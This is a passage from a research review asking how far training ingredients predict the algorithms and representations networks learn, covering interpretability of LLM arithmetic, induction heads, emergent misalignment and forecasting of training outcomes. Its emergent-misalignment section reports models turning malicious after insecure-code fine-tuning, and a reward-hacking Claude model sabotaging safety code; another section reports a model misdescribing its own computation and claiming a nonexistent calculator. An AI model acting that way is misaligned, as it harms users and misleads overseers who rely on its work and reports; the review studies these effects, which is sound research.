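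To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured how similar the networks looked when no real relationship was left. They then rescored 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures, counting only similarity above that level. The correction lowered the correlation between one widely used global measure and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of the ten items closest to a given item are the same in both networks, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Chance has little effect on this measure, since unrelated networks would share only about 1% of neighbours.

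Better models therefore seem to match more closely in which things they represent as similar, but there is little evidence that they match in how far apart they place things. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global, so it is still unclear why their results differ. Even a fully shared arrangement would not show which algorithm the models use, just as the circle of months did not.

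### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two networks with the same output but different internals. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows the network's entire output over the pixel grid. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. The researchers converted this network into a standard layered form, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

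Kumar and colleagues also displayed each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any weight distorted the whole skull. They call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, meaning that it represents one idea in several separate pieces, which interfere with unrelated ideas. The trained network looked no more orderly when they viewed its activations in different coordinates.

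This example compares two ways of finding a network, not two seeds. The evolved network developed through a series of simpler pictures, while the trained one had to match the final picture from the start. The detailed evidence covers only three pictures, and the suggestion that large language models have the same problem is mostly an analogy. But the example shows that knowing a network's output for every input in the training set may not determine its internal organisation. It also shows that the difference in organisation can matter later, since the two networks would respond very differently to further training.

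Schiffman's results do not contradict this. The method keeps only a layer's core, the part that the output depends on. Two networks could have matching cores near the output and still compute them in quite different ways.

### Which levels repeat

| Level | What tends to recur | What tends to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Function, familiar inputs | Accuracy, and the images from diffusion models | Individual answers in small language models |
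| Function, unfamiliar inputs | The rule, when the data or architecture strongly favour one | The rule, when they don't |
| Algorithm | The general method, such as rotations for modular addition | Frequencies, and the kinds and numbers of heads |
| Representation | Which inputs are close together, and what information is present | Distances, and where in the activations the information lies |
| Weights | Little | Almost everything |

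The bottom row matters least for prediction, because many settings of the weights can implement the same program. The second row matters most, because it covers the inputs for which a forecast would be useful. For those inputs, the architecture, data and objective often determine only how likely each outcome is.

Those odds are hard to measure. If one run in five learns a different rule, five runs will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Zhao and colleagues could train 200 networks for each size of their addition model, but pretraining a large language model 200 times is too expensive.

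## What inspection of large language models has found

When repeating the training is too expensive, researchers can still inspect a single trained model. Many have started with addition, because it is easy to say which methods one would expect. A model might add columns and carry, a school method that is probably explained many times in its training text. It might instead have memorised a table of sums, or use something like Clock, the angle-adding algorithm found in small networks. The methods that researchers have found in large models share features with all three but match none of them.

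### Heuristics or a helix

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68. They found the components that affect the answer by replacing each one's activations, one component at a time, with its activations from a different problem. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to produce the answer.

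Most of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. No single neuron identifies 158, but many of them raise its score slightly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. On problems that fit a given pattern, accuracy was about 95%, and disabling all the neurons matched to that pattern lowered it by 29 percentage points on average. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single algorithm or a memorised table.

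Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a slightly newer Llama, and concluded that all three use Clock. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so they described each number a by its position on a line and on four circles, a shape they call a generalised helix:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, T = 10 gives the last digit, and T = 100 gives a rough position between 0 and 99. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later layers convert that into an answer. The model could still add when the researchers replaced the activations for a number with the fitted helix, but not when they used a helix fitted to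 the numbers in a shuffled order.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. That step distinguishes Clock from Pizza. They accept that Clock may be only one of several methods in these models.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is a heuristic in the first account and part of a circle with T = 5 in the second. They differ on whether such neurons work together in an organised way.

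### One sum, step by step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feedforward layers, made of 30 million features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

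1. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

No step carries a 1. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path can be wrong by up to four and still lead to the right answer. The exact path uses a memorised table, but only for single digits. A method like this would explain why Sutter and colleagues could not find a carry variable that Llama 3.1 8B relied on, although that is a different model.

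The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 36 plus 1959, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore reuses the same arithmetic in different contexts, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised particular sentences.

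Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But the features behind the answer were the same as before. This is probably because the model learned to write explanations by imitating human ones, and separately learned whatever method of adding reduced the loss.

Other written reasoning from the same model was sometimes accurate. For the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the traced features suggest that it guessed. In a version where the user suggested an answer, the model worked backward from that answer to produce its reasoning steps. A model's description of its own algorithm is therefore weak evidence unless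 someone checks it against the computation.

### Adding months in base ten

Results from small networks suggest a much more specific prediction for questions about the calendar. Small networks trained on modular addition use circles to add, and language models arrange the months in a circle. A natural prediction is that a language model finds the month six months after August by moving six places around that circle.

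Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. They moved part of the activations at layer 18 from one prompt to another. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Activations from "six months after August" made it complete an ordinary sum with 14, not 2. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations produced different numbers. The transfer from months to sums worked in over 60% of cases, counting those where the output was exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

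The model represents the months as a circle at the position where it reads the month's name. At the last position, where it does the addition, a circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. Someone who correctly predicted the circle from word statistics could still easily have been wrong about the algorithm. The small networks trained only on modular addition were a poor guide, probably because they had no ordinary addition to reuse, whereas a language model does.

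The same study largely reconciles the heuristics with the helix. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 account for most of that layer's contribution to sums. Disabling them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the position of the sum on one circle. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other. This may be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, though the study covers only one model and doesn't explain how 14 becomes February.

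Other work suggests that this kind of reuse is common. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models, and found a set of important neurons shared across the formats. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the failures. These activations come from layers where the model is already forming the answer, so copying them may simply transfer the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the formats share a way of representing answers than that they share every step of the calculation.

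Longer sums require something more, because a model that writes from left to right needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, an open model that they asked to add three ten-digit numbers. A shorter example is 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, which together make

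1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51

hundreds. The carry is the whole part of this number, 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of the 1.51 and in effect rounds it down. Mistakes should then be mostly off by one and cluster where the true value is close to a whole number, and both predictions were correct. Their internal evidence comes mainly from probes and from maps of the last layer, so it is stronger on what information is present than on how the model uses it.

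### Induction heads

Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2021) identified induction heads in small transformers. These heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then looked for them in large models and proposed, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, that they might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In models with only attention layers, the heads formed at the point in training when the models became better at using context, and removing the heads damaged that ability. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was weaker and mainly correlational.

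Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival explanation for in-context learning, function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, the output stands for something like "give the capital". When researchers add this output to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model often performs the task anyway. To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, insert a head's average output from correct prompts, and measure how much more likely the model becomes to give the right answer.

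Yin and Steinhardt disabled either induction heads or function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy far more, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy, but some heads behave in both ways. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were spared, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as much damage as disabling random heads.

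Part of the disagreement is about what in-context learning means. The 2022 work measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank as models grew. Veitsman and colleagues found that induction heads in GPT-2 also matter for copying.

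The forecast from small models was therefore right that large models would contain induction heads, but wrong that these heads would account for most of their learning from examples in the prompt. In the smallest of the 12 models, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects, so studying only that size would have been misleading. The two kinds of head may still be related, because many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, while none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads.

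### Sequences from hidden Markov models

With hidden Markov models, theorists had candidate algorithms ready before anyone looked inside a large model. Language models predict the output of such a source surprisingly well from a single long sequence in the prompt. One candidate is the spectral method. It counts how often pairs and triples of symbols occur and uses them to build a matrix for each symbol x,

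B(x) = P₂⁻¹P₃(x),

where P₂ holds the frequencies of pairs and P₃(x) those of triples with x in the middle. Multiplying by B(x) updates an estimate of the hidden state each time x appears. A simpler candidate, the finite-window predictor, looks only at the last few symbols.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, showed that a transformer could carry out either finite-window prediction or the spectral method. Their construction for the spectral method needs a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. They then trained a small transformer on one source with three hidden states, and it learned a finite-window predictor rather than the spectral method. It attended mostly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

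However, the test put the spectral construction at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the smallest network that could do the task, with one layer and one attention head, and the spectral construction needs more layers than that. All the training sequences came from the same source, so the network could store the source's properties in its weights instead of inferring them from the prompt.

Dai and colleagues compared 12 pretrained models with known algorithms on sequences from 75 sources. The models' predictions generally approached the ideal as sequences got longer, but no single algorithm matched them on every source and at every length. The researchers then examined the activations of one model, Qwen3-1.7B. They replaced the part that encoded a candidate algorithm's intermediate result and checked whether the model's prediction changed as it would under that algorithm.

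For one source, the latest symbol almost reveals the hidden state, so counting pairs of symbols is enough. Changing the pair-based signal changed the model's prediction almost as effectively as changing the ideal estimate of the hidden state. Another source has noisy symbols and a hidden state that changes slowly, so good predictions need a longer memory. The pair-based signal was still easy to read from the activations, but changing it had essentially no effect on the prediction. The finite-window predictor was the most effective candidate across both sources. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use finite-window approximations even where a longer memory would give better predictions.

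The fractal pattern of beliefs that Shai and colleagues had predicted for small transformers also appeared in a large language model, in a noisier form. In OLMo-2-1B, however, a probe could accurately read the ideal estimate of the hidden state, but replacing the activations that contained it did not steer the output. Dai and colleagues had proofs that a transformer could run each of several algorithms, so such a proof doesn't make any one of them likely.

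### What inspection can miss

Even successful inspections explain only part of a model. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of the successes. Their substitute for the feedforward layers is imperfect, and they take the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. The helix is also incomplete, and on division, multiplication and a simple equation it preserved less of what the model used than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

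Researchers' expectations also affect what they find. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic by looking at neurons and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped a type by at least 60%. They acknowledge that people may impose their own categories this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the circle with T = 100 partly because people count in base ten. Dai and colleagues could find only the best algorithm on their list, and two of its three classes were versions of a finite-window predictor.

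Periodic patterns in number representations do not by themselves show that a model has learned structure useful for arithmetic, though several researchers had taken peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 as evidence of this. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same peaks in every system they examined, and even in a list of how often each number appears in text, which involves no model. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text. Both had the peaks, but a linear probe could recover a number's last digit only from the transformer. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the transformer still had the peaks but no longer contained the information about digits.

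Peaks alone are therefore not evidence of an algorithm, though this doesn't undermine the causal tests of the helix. Fu and colleagues also reported a result that is closer to a usable prediction. In models trained only on addition, splitting long numbers into several tokens led to circular representations, because the model had to compute remainders. When each number was a single token, the result depended on the learning rule.

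A better check on a discovered program is whether it predicts something new, such as which problems the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found that the sums Llama 3 got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, though they had thought it might fail on sums that match too few of its heuristics. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the failures, which fits the researchers' account but would do little to predict a particular mistake.

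## Predictions written down before training

Most of the explanations so far came after the results they explain. Someone who already knows a result can usually find a reason for it, and could often have found an equally good reason for the opposite result. A prediction written down in advance avoids this problem. It still matters whether the model had already been trained, because predicting how a trained model will do on a new test is easier than predicting what training will produce.

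### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in February 2025, is the best-known result that researchers failed to foresee. Evans described the experiment on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which means they trained it a little further on a small set of 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user who seems to be a beginner asks for simple code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

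The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and sometimes gave dangerous suggestions to users who said they were bored. On eight questions chosen because they brought out this behaviour, 20% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 6% on questions fixed in advance, which is a fairer estimate. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of tries.

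Several comparisons suggest that the hidden harm to the user in the insecure code caused the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, Evans (2025) reported almost no misalignment after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested and given a reason for wanting. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also behaved differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

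The team found the effect by accident while testing whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. The model that wrote insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment. Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and asked the model some unrelated questions. Evans at first suspected that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

Evans said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. The team had also run a small survey that asked people to predict the outcome without telling them it was surprising, and the respondents didn't expect it. Evans gave no odds, so it is unclear whether they thought the result impossible or just unlikely. The survey is still valuable because it asked people before they heard the result, and results tend to seem obvious afterwards.

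The forecasters knew the training ingredients. But as in the puzzle of the six labelled strings, the examples were consistent with more than one outcome. The 6,000 examples show how to answer requests for code, and they fit any behaviour elsewhere. Evans has since suggested that the model's behaviour changed so broadly because fine-tuning makes insecure code more probable, and one way to do that is to make the assistant's character more malicious in general. A character that is malicious only when writing Python, and kind the rest of the time, hardly ever appears in pretraining text.

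An inductive bias towards familiar characters is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't obviously predict a rate of 6% rather than 0% or 100%. Evans answers that once the model reliably writes insecure code, nothing in the data trains it to become any more malicious. He also says that nobody really knows where the numbers come from.

The details have been hard to predict too. Evans recalled that the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o, perhaps 60% of the time on the eight questions. Weaker models were affected less, possibly because they didn't recognise what was wrong with the code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples. Most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

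### Later surprises

AI companies also train "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff can measure what a model could do without safeguards. According to Evans's interview with 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's versions turned out to have some malicious tendencies. The company had not intended this, and staff used the models for a while without realising it. Unlike the insecure-code experiment, this happened during ordinary work.

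Evans described another case in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some with a loophole that let the model score well without doing the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding. When researchers had it help with the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project. The experimenters had set out to make the insecure-code experiment more realistic, so they partly succeeded in extrapolating from its surprising result.

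Once researchers knew what to look for, they could produce emergent misalignment with other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts outside the training topic. Someone who had seen the first result could have made a good guess at the other two.

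### Forecasts from the model before fine-tuning

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, turn a dataset into a forecast of how it will change a model's character. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain why the method should work and test it. It has three steps:

1. Run the model with instructions to be evil and with instructions to be kind, and subtract the average activations. The difference is a direction v, the persona vector for "evil".
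2. For each training example, with prompt x and answer y, have the original model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt.
3. Score the example by how much further the training answer lies along v than the model's own answer:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a stands for the activations at a chosen layer.

The subtraction matters because training on an answer the model would have given anyway changes little. If a training answer scores 3.0 along v and the model's own answer scores 2.8, the difference is 0.2. If the model's own answer scores 0.5 instead, the difference is 2.5, and the example should shift the model much more towards the trait.

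Kowal and colleagues derive this score from influence functions, an older method for estimating how one training example affects a trained model. The full calculation uses the gradients with respect to all the weights and a large matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. They replace this matrix with the identity and ignore how activations at a layer depend on the weights. This leaves the direction in which training pushes the activations, which they approximate by the difference between the two answers. These are crude simplifications, so the score must be justified by how well it works.

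To test it, they took four datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, in which half the examples were harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. The resulting models were substantially less evil, according to another language model that judged their answers. The method that keeps the gradients needs more computation and gave the best results, but in many settings the simple score worked about as well as ordinary influence functions. The simple score took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

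This is a forecast because every score comes from the model before fine-tuning. But the forecaster has to choose which traits to test. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to two kinds of training text that implant the same false facts in a model. Only the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, separated the two kinds on all seven facts. The vectors for evil and callousness each gave the opposite result on three facts. Testing a fixed set of traits can't detect changes in traits outside that set. Someone using this method in 2024 might have foreseen emergent misalignment, but only if they had thought to check a set of coding examples for evil.

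In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a change of persona is the right description. In one model, the directions associated with misalignment after training on medical advice and on financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

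They propose distance as a predictor instead. Before any fine-tuning, they averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew evil answers more often. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. For the original models, it was only −0.07.

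These correlations probably overstate how well the method would forecast misalignment. Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after fine-tuning, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. The main measure also uses only the prompts. In the original experiment, the secure-code and insecure-code datasets had almost the same prompts, so their distances would be almost the same, yet training on the secure code produced hardly any misalignment. So distance may predict where misalignment will spread, but not whether a dataset will cause it.

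In the same work, rewriting the examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code with the same content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A forecaster who considered only the content of the examples might miss an effect this large.

### Weak spots derived from the objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived their predictions from the training objective instead of a model's activations. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next word of text from the internet. A system trained this way should favour probable text even when probability is irrelevant to the question. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would be more accurate when the task is common, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable.

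"Embers of Autoregression" tested the prediction that language models are more accurate when the correct output is probable text, using 11 tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program that worked letter by letter would do equally well on any message. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. This gap is evidence against a purely letter-by-letter method, so the prediction bears on the algorithm as well as on accuracy.

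Other results from GPT-4 followed the same pattern:

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a probable sentence | 53% when it isn't |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | 42% for the most common version | 23% for a rare version |
| Encode a message in a cipher | 21% when the message is a probable sentence | 11% when it isn't |

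GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, but it also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 appears more often in text than 29. Given a cipher with an unusual shift, it decoded a sentence about planning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

The evidence has some limits as a test of prediction. Both models already existed, and earlier studies had reported related weaknesses. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the models to fail, and they predicted the direction of each effect but not its size. But they derived their predictions from one training ingredient without looking inside a model, and most of them could easily have been wrong.

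Newer models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds a second objective. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The effect of task rarity mostly disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking the model to sort words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. On some rare tasks, the model was as accurate as on the common version but wrote much more reasoning.

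*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It decoded a cipher but often questioned its answer because the output did not make sense in English. On simple counting, reasoning may have nearly removed the problem. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with extensive reasoning. Two of them made no mistakes either way. The test used only five items and didn't compare probable answers with improbable ones, so it shows that errors have become rare but doesn't establish that the bias has gone. A forecast based on next-word prediction alone would now overstate these weaknesses because it leaves out part of the training.

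### Choosing data to get an algorithm

If researchers know how data affect a network's internal structure, they should be able to work backwards from a structure they want to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to do this. Their basic quantity is the susceptibility, which is how much some measurement of the network changes when one kind of training example gets slightly more weight. For small changes,

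dμ = χ dh,

where dh lists the changes in the weight given to each kind of example, dμ lists the resulting changes in the measurements, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. To get a desired dμ, they solve this equation for the smallest suitable dh.

They first tried it on induction heads. In a small language model with two attention layers, they identified the tokens most closely linked to these heads and retrained the model with different weights on those tokens. At zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At double or quadruple weight, they formed sooner. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head, while those with quadruple weight often had three. Repeated text was already known to lead to induction heads, so the direction of this result isn't surprising.

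The harder test was to predict which of two algorithms networks would learn. Wang and Murfet used the bracket task, in which the counting rule and the nesting rule both fit every training string. Singular learning theory predicts that networks tend to learn the rule with the smaller learning coefficient λ, so examples that raise λ for one rule should make networks more likely to learn the other.

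They measured the susceptibilities in 30 networks that had already learned the task and found two informative kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other and mostly run in the wrong order, such as `))()()`. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them to the training set doesn't indicate which rule is right.

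Wang and Murfet predicted that adding almost nested strings would favour the counting rule and that adding almost equal strings would favour the nesting rule. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on strings where the rules disagree. A network that follows the nesting rule scores close to 1 on this test, and one that follows the counting rule scores close to 0.

| Training data | Average score |
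|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | 0.497 |

Both predictions were right about the direction, and in the first case all 100 networks learned the counting rule. In the second case, the added strings should have raised λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and fell further for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that is accurate only for very small changes.

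Patterning comes closer than the other methods to predicting a learned program, but it requires trained examples of both programs. It couldn't have identified these two rules as the candidates or predicted what share of networks would learn each.

### Forecasting the loss

Scaling laws are the most established forecasts of what training will produce. One common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

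where L is the final loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other five numbers to completed runs and then use the formula to predict a larger one. If α is 0.3, for example, a network with ten times as many weights has half as large a second term.

The formula does not refer to the algorithm a model learns, and models with the same loss can behave differently. In the insecure-code experiment, as Evans points out, the model needed to be malicious only on coding prompts to do well on its training data. A model that stayed kind on all other prompts could have reached the same loss.

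Several recent studies test whether people or AI systems can forecast more than a fitted curve can. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Their system combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it beat a group of human experts by a large margin. It did about as well on unpublished ideas (63.6%), so it wasn't simply remembering results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for such comparisons can match or beat the leading general models.

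In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. They collected 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs, on tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Five models saw the current code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score before any training. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual results. All five models underestimated large effects. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

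Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first 20% of a training run's curve, along with the run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The benchmark contains 682 real runs. Repeating the last observed value scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, only slightly better than a curve-fitting program that had no information about the experiment (0.62). On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores instead of examples, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. When allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, every forecaster missed more than half of the runs that later failed.

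The strongest language models that Zhao and colleagues tested could recognise the effect of a setting much better than they could predict it. When shown two finished curves and two sets of settings, the models matched them correctly 82–86% of the time. But when the researchers made the matches from the same models' forecasts, accuracy was close to chance.

A more encouraging result came from runs in which a code change took effect only after the part of the curve that the forecasters saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were given a description of the change, which froze some of the weights, and both correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would add 0.098 to the loss, and it added 0.116. However, every pair tested the same change, so the result is closer to one good prediction than to 36 independent ones. Examples of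 related runs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%, which suggests that much of the skill comes from extrapolation.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Information used | Made before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on insecure code: how the model will change | A description of the experiment | Hearing the result | Wrong |
| McCoy and colleagues: which inputs GPT-4 will find hard | The objective | Testing the model | Right direction, no sizes given |
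| Persona vectors: which examples will push a model towards a trait | The original model and a chosen trait | Fine-tuning | Right for the traits tested |
| Wang and Murfet: which bracket rule will become more common | Networks that had already learned each rule | Retraining | Right twice, once for the wrong reason |
| Scaling laws: the final loss | Smaller runs | The larger run | Accurate enough to plan with |
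| Bansal and colleagues: how a change will affect the score | The code and the proposed change | Training | Right direction 82% of the time at best |
| Zhao and colleagues: the rest of a training curve | The first fifth of the run and its settings | The rest of the run | Good for loss, weaker for rewards, poor for failures |

Only the bracket forecast is about which of two algorithms a network learns, and it relied on the most information from networks already trained on the task. The C-RASP predictions about longer inputs require only the rule itself, but they concern behaviour rather than algorithms. The formula for in-context learning selects between two named predictors, but only after researchers have fitted its constants to trained networks.

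The human and AI forecasters in these studies predicted scores and curves, never the programs that networks learn. Testing predictions about learned programs would take little compute with small networks. Forecasters could see the bracket task and a network's depth and weight decay, then predict what share of 100 seeds will learn the nesting rule. Their predictions would be easy to score, but the right answer would be hard to guess because depth and weight decay interact oddly on this task.

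## Arguments about which goals training favours

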